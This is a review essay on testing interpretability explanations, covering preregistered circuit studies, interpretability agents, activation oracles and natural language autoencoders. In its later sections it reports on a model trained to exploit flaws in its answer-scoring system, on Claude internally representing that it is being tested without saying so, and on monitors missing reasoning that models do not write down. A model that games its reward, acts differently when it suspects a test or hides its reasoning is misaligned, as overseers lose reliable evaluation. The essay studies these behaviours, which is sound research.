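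Lee and colleagues want explanations to be reproducible and predictive as well as falsifiable. They give the example of a neuron that makes a translation program choose the masculine form for "doctor" in Spanish, when all the doctors in the program's training data are men. The neuron might detect doctors, which would be a worrying bias, or it might detect men. Both labels are falsifiable, and both will hold up whenever someone repeats the analysis on similar data. But they predict different results for a man who isn't a doctor, so researchers can test that case to distinguish them.

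People can keep defending a claim that is falsifiable in principle if nobody has said beforehand which result would count against it. McCann (2026) tried to prevent this in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* by setting four numerical thresholds before the analysis. The paper studies a transformer with about 104,000 weights that reads a sequence of brackets and outputs, among other things, how many are still open. McCann wrote a specification of what each part does and tested it on this network, then on four others trained separately with the same input and output weights.

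| What McCann compared | Threshold | Original network | Four other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs (KL divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 0.00017: failed | Three passed, one failed |
| Weights (largest mean squared difference) | Below 0.001 | 0: passed | 0.26 to 0.30: all failed |
| Predicted and measured patching effects (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9996: passed | 0.52 to 0.69: all failed |
| Predicted and measured ablation effects (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9997: passed | Same measurement as for patching |

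McCann points out that the original network passed three of the four tests only trivially. The specification was the network's own weights with labels added, so the weights had to match. The method for predicting the effects of patching and ablation had to agree with the measurements, apart from small numerical errors. The only real test was of the outputs, which missed the threshold by a factor of 1.74.

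The original plan was stricter. It called for a specification compiled from a human-written program, so the specification could have differed from the network. It also called for another way of predicting patching effects, but in three of five networks those predictions tended to run opposite to the measured effects, so McCann replaced the method. McCann explains both changes, and the second corrected a flaw. But together the changes turned three tests that the explanation could have failed into tests it had to pass. Fixing a threshold in advance gives little protection if researchers can still change what they measure.

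The failures on the other four networks were more informative, because they led McCann to propose that separately trained networks do the same computation in rotated coordinates, like maps of the same place drawn with north pointing in different directions. McCann then tested this idea on nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70M. In the later layers, a sparse autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than always guessing the average would. After a single rotation, it accounted for 85% to 99% of their variation, depending on the layer.

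### Exploring first and testing later

The rotation idea illustrates an objection to strict advance planning. Researchers often can't state a good hypothesis about a network until they have spent a long time exploring it. Wang and colleagues didn't expect backup heads and might never have found them if they had run only planned tests. Thresholds chosen before anyone knows the network can also be arbitrary. For example, a useful explanation might reach a correlation of only 0.9 and miss a threshold of 0.99.

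This is a good argument for exploring freely, but not for presenting the findings as though they had passed a test. Researchers can do both kinds of work in one paper if they label each. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) includes a table that marks each analysis as preregistered, exploratory or a pilot. Another category is for analyses that the researchers thought of late, but for which they decided how to interpret the results before seeing them. This precaution takes little effort and suits interpretability well, since new experiments often take only minutes.

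Some recent studies have reported failed predictions that would have been easy to leave out. *Not One Belief* (2026) preregistered two hypotheses about what happens when a user tries to persuade a model of something false. The first was that the model would express more confidence afterward, but it expressed less. The second was that a signal inside the model would predict the correctness of its next answer better than its expressed confidence did, but the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. The paper labels nearly everything else exploratory. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the geometry of features in Google's Gemma, found the opposite of what it had set out to support. Its plan had fixed the analysis beforehand, so readers have less reason to suspect that the analysis was adjusted to produce this result.

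One drawback of separating the two stages is that the second needs new material. Nobody can now predict how GPT-2 small will behave on the original name-completion sentences without knowledge of earlier results. Researchers can still write new kinds of sentence or, like McCann, use separately trained copies of a network. Such copies are harder to obtain for the largest models, which companies rarely train twice.

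### Right predictions from the wrong mechanism

Even a risky prediction that comes true may not establish which mechanism a network uses, because a wrong explanation predicts correctly wherever it agrees with the right one. Li and colleagues showed this with 270 small transformers that judged strings of parentheses. Every training string was either correctly nested or had unequal numbers of "(" and ")", so a network could get them all right by checking the nesting or by just counting. Strings like ")(" reveal which rule it learned, since the numbers are equal but the nesting is wrong.

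The researchers examined attention patterns only on familiar strings. In some networks, a head's attention tracked the positions at which ")" had so far outnumbered "(", which is where nesting goes wrong. Networks with such a head usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. The attention patterns thus predicted behavior on a new kind of input, although Lee and colleagues rate such patterns as neither falsifiable nor predictive.

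The natural explanation is that these heads detect bad nesting and so cause the network to reject the string. Li and colleagues tested this by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. One of the two main types of head had always attended more to the positions where nesting had gone wrong. Networks whose heads behaved this way on the new strings got worse at applying the nesting rule, as expected. The other type, which was much more common, had switched its attention depending on how the string ended. Networks with that type got better at applying the rule, so the head had been interfering with the rule's use even though its presence reliably indicated that a network had learned nesting.

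Ablation on familiar strings would not have revealed this. Equal attention lowered accuracy on those strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effect on a network's accuracy there correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effect on new strings. Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms may compensate on familiar inputs but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. They also cite a 2025 study by Huang and others in which features with a causal role predicted a model's errors on new inputs better than other features did, so knowing the mechanism can still help with prediction.

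Li and colleagues regard prediction as a worthwhile goal whether or not the pattern causes the behavior. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to know how a network will judge an unfamiliar string. But someone who tried to make the network stricter about nesting by strengthening the more common type of head would probably make it less strict.

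## Explanations written by language models

Language models already label sparse autoencoder features. Paulo and colleagues note that these features can number in the millions, too many for people to label by hand. Newer systems do more of a researcher's work. Some choose their own experiments on an attention head and then describe what it does, and others turn an activation directly into a few paragraphs of English.

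Explanations written by language models make hindsight plausibility harder to deal with. A language model can quickly write a fluent explanation of almost any set of results, so a detailed account no longer means that anyone has spent long on it. The model may also have read the published explanation during training. If so, it can give an attention head's accepted label without using the results, unlike a person who labels the head after seeing them.

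### An agent that explains circuits

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent, a language model that chooses its own next steps and uses software tools to carry them out. It runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The researchers give it 20 prompts for a task, one part of a known circuit, and some initial results. It then repeats three steps:

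1. Study the results of the previous experiments.
2. Write three to five hypotheses that could explain them.
3. Choose the next experiments and give a reason for each.

The agent has four tools. One lists the tokens in a prompt, and another shows which tokens an attention head attends to. A third does activation patching, including on prompts that the agent writes itself. The fourth is the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to an activation from an earlier layer to show which words already score highest. Once the agent has a final description of every part, Claude groups the parts with similar descriptions.

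Haklay and colleagues tested the system on six circuits that people had already explained:

| Task | Model | Parts | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Name completion | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Comparing years | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Completing acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Naming an object's color | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
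| Tracking objects in boxes | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the agent's descriptions by matching each one to the published description that fitted it best. The agent scored a point if that was the published description of the same part. When a circuit has only two published groups, random picks would be right about half the time, so a high score on comparing years means less than the same score on name completion.

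For comparison, the researchers gave Claude a fixed set of results from ten prompts and asked it for a description in one pass, with no further experiments. Both systems' explanations matched the published ones fairly well, though not consistently. The agent did about as well as the one-pass version, even though it made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 each time it analyzed a part.

The scoring counted only the final description, so it may have missed an advantage of the agent, which tried to test its ideas on new cases. In one experiment, the agent replaced the people in a name-completion sentence with "the company" and "the client" to find out whether a head responds to grammatical roles or to the idea of giving. The one-pass version could not run such tests.

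Some of the published descriptions were also questionable. Earlier researchers had labeled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large text collection, and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The label could still be right for name-completion sentences, where the head may behave more regularly. But it does not fit most of the Pile examples, so an agent that reported the inconsistency could lose a point even though its description was more accurate than the published one.

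### Memorized and guessed answers

Haklay and colleagues asked Claude to describe the name-completion circuit without giving it any results. Claude listed the heads by layer and number and described the role of each class. GPT-5 also showed signs of having memorized the circuit, so both the system under test and its judge had probably been trained on the answers. Claude did not claim familiarity with the published explanation of the task with objects in boxes, but it guessed a similar algorithm.

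The agent's reports gave little sign that Claude was recalling the original paper. Claude never mentioned recognizing the name-completion task during the analysis, and most of its descriptions didn't use the paper's terms. It also made mistakes, which a reader might take as evidence that it was working the answers out. But one description from the one-pass version revealed the recall by using the paper's phrase "name mover".

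To find out whether the systems used the experimental results at all, the researchers mixed each result with a randomly shuffled version of itself:

$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{real result}+\alpha\times\text{shuffled result}$$

Accuracy hardly fell until $\alpha$ passed 0.7, and then it fell sharply for both systems, so memory alone can't account for their performance. But a model that has read the paper could still need the results to recognize which of the known classes a head belongs to. A better test would use a circuit that the model can't have read about. Researchers could train new networks to contain a chosen circuit, as Gupta and colleagues did for InterpBench, and keep the answers private.

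### Exchanging heads with the same description

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They swapped the weights that control where each head attends and, separately, the weights that control what it adds. They measured how much each swap changed the next-token probabilities on 40 examples, and used the average as the distance between the two heads.

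They then checked whether heads in the same group were close together. For a head whose average distance is $a$ to the rest of its group and $b$ to the nearest other group, the score is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

With $a=0.2$ and $b=0.5$, for example, it is 0.6. The highest possible score is 1, and a negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. These are the averages for five of the six tasks:

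| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Object colors | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The systems' groups scored better than random ones but usually worse than the published ones, whose scores were not high either. Groupings that agreed more with the published ones also tended to score better, except for name completion in Pythia-160M, where agreement and score were almost unrelated.

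The test is seriously limited because it doesn't evaluate the descriptions. If Claude grouped the heads correctly but described every group wrongly, the score would be the same. The test could also separate heads that do the same job in different layers, because their weights may be suited to different inputs. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept and suggest using it to pick the best of several runs. The best grouping for acronyms scored 0.30, well above the published grouping, but it was the best of fifteen, so some of the difference may be due to luck.

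### Training a model to read activations

Other tools take an activation as input and answer in words. *LatentQA*, by Pan and colleagues (2024), trains a language model on activations paired with questions and answers about them. The activations might come from a chat in which the assistant was told earlier to discuss quantum mechanics, so the correct answer is known during training. *Activation Oracles* (2025), by Karvonen and colleagues, extends this to arbitrary questions, including ones very unlike those in training. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training data also include yes-or-no classification tasks and tasks that involve predicting the text before or after a series of activations.

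An oracle's correct answer can be misleading. *Building Better Activation Oracles* points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and then answer from that text. For example, it might correctly report that a user is a doctor because it recovered the words "my patients", which doesn't show whether the original model inferred the user's profession. A negative answer can also mislead, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept's presence in an activation and the oracle's ability to report it.

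The wording of an answer doesn't help readers judge it either. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that the answers don't indicate how certain the oracle is, and that an oracle's stated confidence gives almost no information about whether it is right. Asking the same question several times and keeping only answers that mostly agree reduces invented content, but it can't catch a mistake that the oracle makes every time.

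*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that explains activations without being asked questions. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation $h$ into a short text. A second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and produces an estimate $\hat h$ of the activation. Training reduces the squared error $\|h-\hat h\|^2$. According to Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, the developers can't check directly whether a text is accurate, so they count it as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

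Reconstruction is a stricter test than whether a text sounds right, although the two models could in principle have passed it by using a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for such a code by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the texts' ordinary meaning.

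The texts sound plausible partly because the verbalizer was first trained to imitate reasonable guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.5 pieces of text and asked what a language model reading them must be "thinking about", then trained the verbalizer to produce similar answers from activations. Opus had seen no activations, and the researchers acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness". The style of these guesses persisted through the later training, so it is not evidence that a text is accurate.

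### How often the texts are right

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the texts in five settings where they knew what an activation should contain. Performance generally improved with training, though sometimes only a little; on a classification test with Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that could read the original input would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests are more useful for comparing versions of the tool than for showing that it finds something new.

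The researchers also found a substantial rate of false statements about the input in the texts. This rate stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. To study these errors, the researchers had another model extract checkable statements and compare them with the input. Broad themes were right more often than details. One text correctly indicated that a passage was about Korean historical records but named a source that the passage did not mention.

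True statements were also more likely than false ones to recur in the texts for neighboring tokens, and deleting them damaged the reconstruction more, though the difference in damage was too noisy to settle individual cases. Both results concern statements about the input, which readers can check directly, but there is no transcript of the model's internal state to check statements about that state against.

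The researchers dealt with this by predicting how the texts should change. In some safety tests, Claude seems to represent that it is being tested without writing so. If the texts pick this up, they should mention testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use. The researchers checked the texts at 50 random tokens per transcript and measured the share of transcripts with at least one such mention. The share was 4% for ordinary coding transcripts (2 of 50) and above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, Claude had never written that it suspected a test. When the researchers made the prompts of 11 evaluations more realistic, the share fell or stayed the same in each, though some of the differences were within noise.

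These predictions could have failed, so they are better evidence than a convincing text. But realistic prompts also look less like tests to any reader. The verbalizer might recover some of the prompt from the activation and infer that it comes from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer could make inferences beyond what the activation contains. In another experiment, they kept the prompts fixed and changed Claude's activations along a direction associated with being tested. The verbalizer's mentions of testing rose and fell as expected. This suggests that the verbalizer can read that direction, but it doesn't show how often Claude uses the direction in ordinary evaluations.

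In the most convincing case, the explanations led researchers to evidence outside the network. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the explanations mentioned that language long before the answer began. The researchers suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English with untranslated answers, and they then found such data.

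They also had auditing agents investigate a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Agents with the new tool found the root cause more often than agents without it, even when they had no access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. However, the tool's success depended on which layer it was trained on. The texts from a version trained on a later layer described some of the model's odd habits but not the scoring system behind them. A researcher who had tried only that layer would have missed the explanation, and the texts would not have shown that anything was missing.

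Asking direct questions seems to make invented content harder to spot. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10%. They suggest that a question gives the oracle material for a plausible answer. An oracle asked whether a model represents the user as Russian can guess, so a text that mentions Russian unprompted is stronger evidence.

Even an accurate text of this kind describes only what an activation contains at one point. A mechanistic explanation would also show which parts of the network put that content there and what later parts do with it.

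### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work. The team now favors research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Complete mechanistic accounts have proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that do this. The team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

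The change came partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems. Monitoring is also easier than explaining, because if a monitor flags a transcript for the wrong reason, a person can read it and dismiss the warning. Missed problems are more serious because nobody reads a transcript that the monitor has passed, which fits the team's reluctance to rely on these tools alone. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, away from what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues) calls ambitious reverse-engineering.

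Others are more optimistic about explaining the network itself. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most neurons are understandable without a sparse autoencoder, and wants agents to run large-scale experiments on them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons partly by their automated descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The descriptions were good enough to help find useful neurons, but a description can do this and still be wrong in detail.

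### More explanations and more tests

*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) argues that AI tools could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. It cites experiments in which people trusted AI more when tasks seemed objective and when the workload was heavy. Research on networks with thousands of parts seems objective and involves a heavy workload. Besides the illusion of explanatory depth, the paper warns of two others. Scientists may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit their AI tools, and they may think a tool is neutral when it reflects its training data and its developers' views.

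Haklay and colleagues' study may illustrate two of the risks that Messeri and Crockett describe. Its agent can test only ideas that its four tools can address. GPT-5 had apparently learned the published labels it was judging against, so it may be less impartial than it looks. Messeri and Crockett argue that these risks exist, but they don't establish how often interpretability researchers are misled in these ways.

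Language models also make it practical to run far more tests of each explanation on held-out behavior. Suppose a wrong label predicts correctly in 90% of random cases. It has about a 35% chance of passing ten independent tests, but only about a 0.003% chance of passing 100. A person would rarely run 100 tests on one attention head, but an agent can do so for every head in a circuit. Still, if language models wrote a million labels this bad, about 27 of them would pass all 100 tests, so the number of tests per label has to grow with the number of labels.

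The tests also have to come from a source other than the explanation. A model that has labeled a neuron "football scores" may write tests about football and other sports but omit "1914–18", which random sampling would soon turn up. When the agent designs its own experiments, it could record what each hypothesis predicts before seeing the result. Haklay and colleagues' agent already had to state the purpose of every experiment, but its score did not depend on whether its hypotheses had predicted the results.
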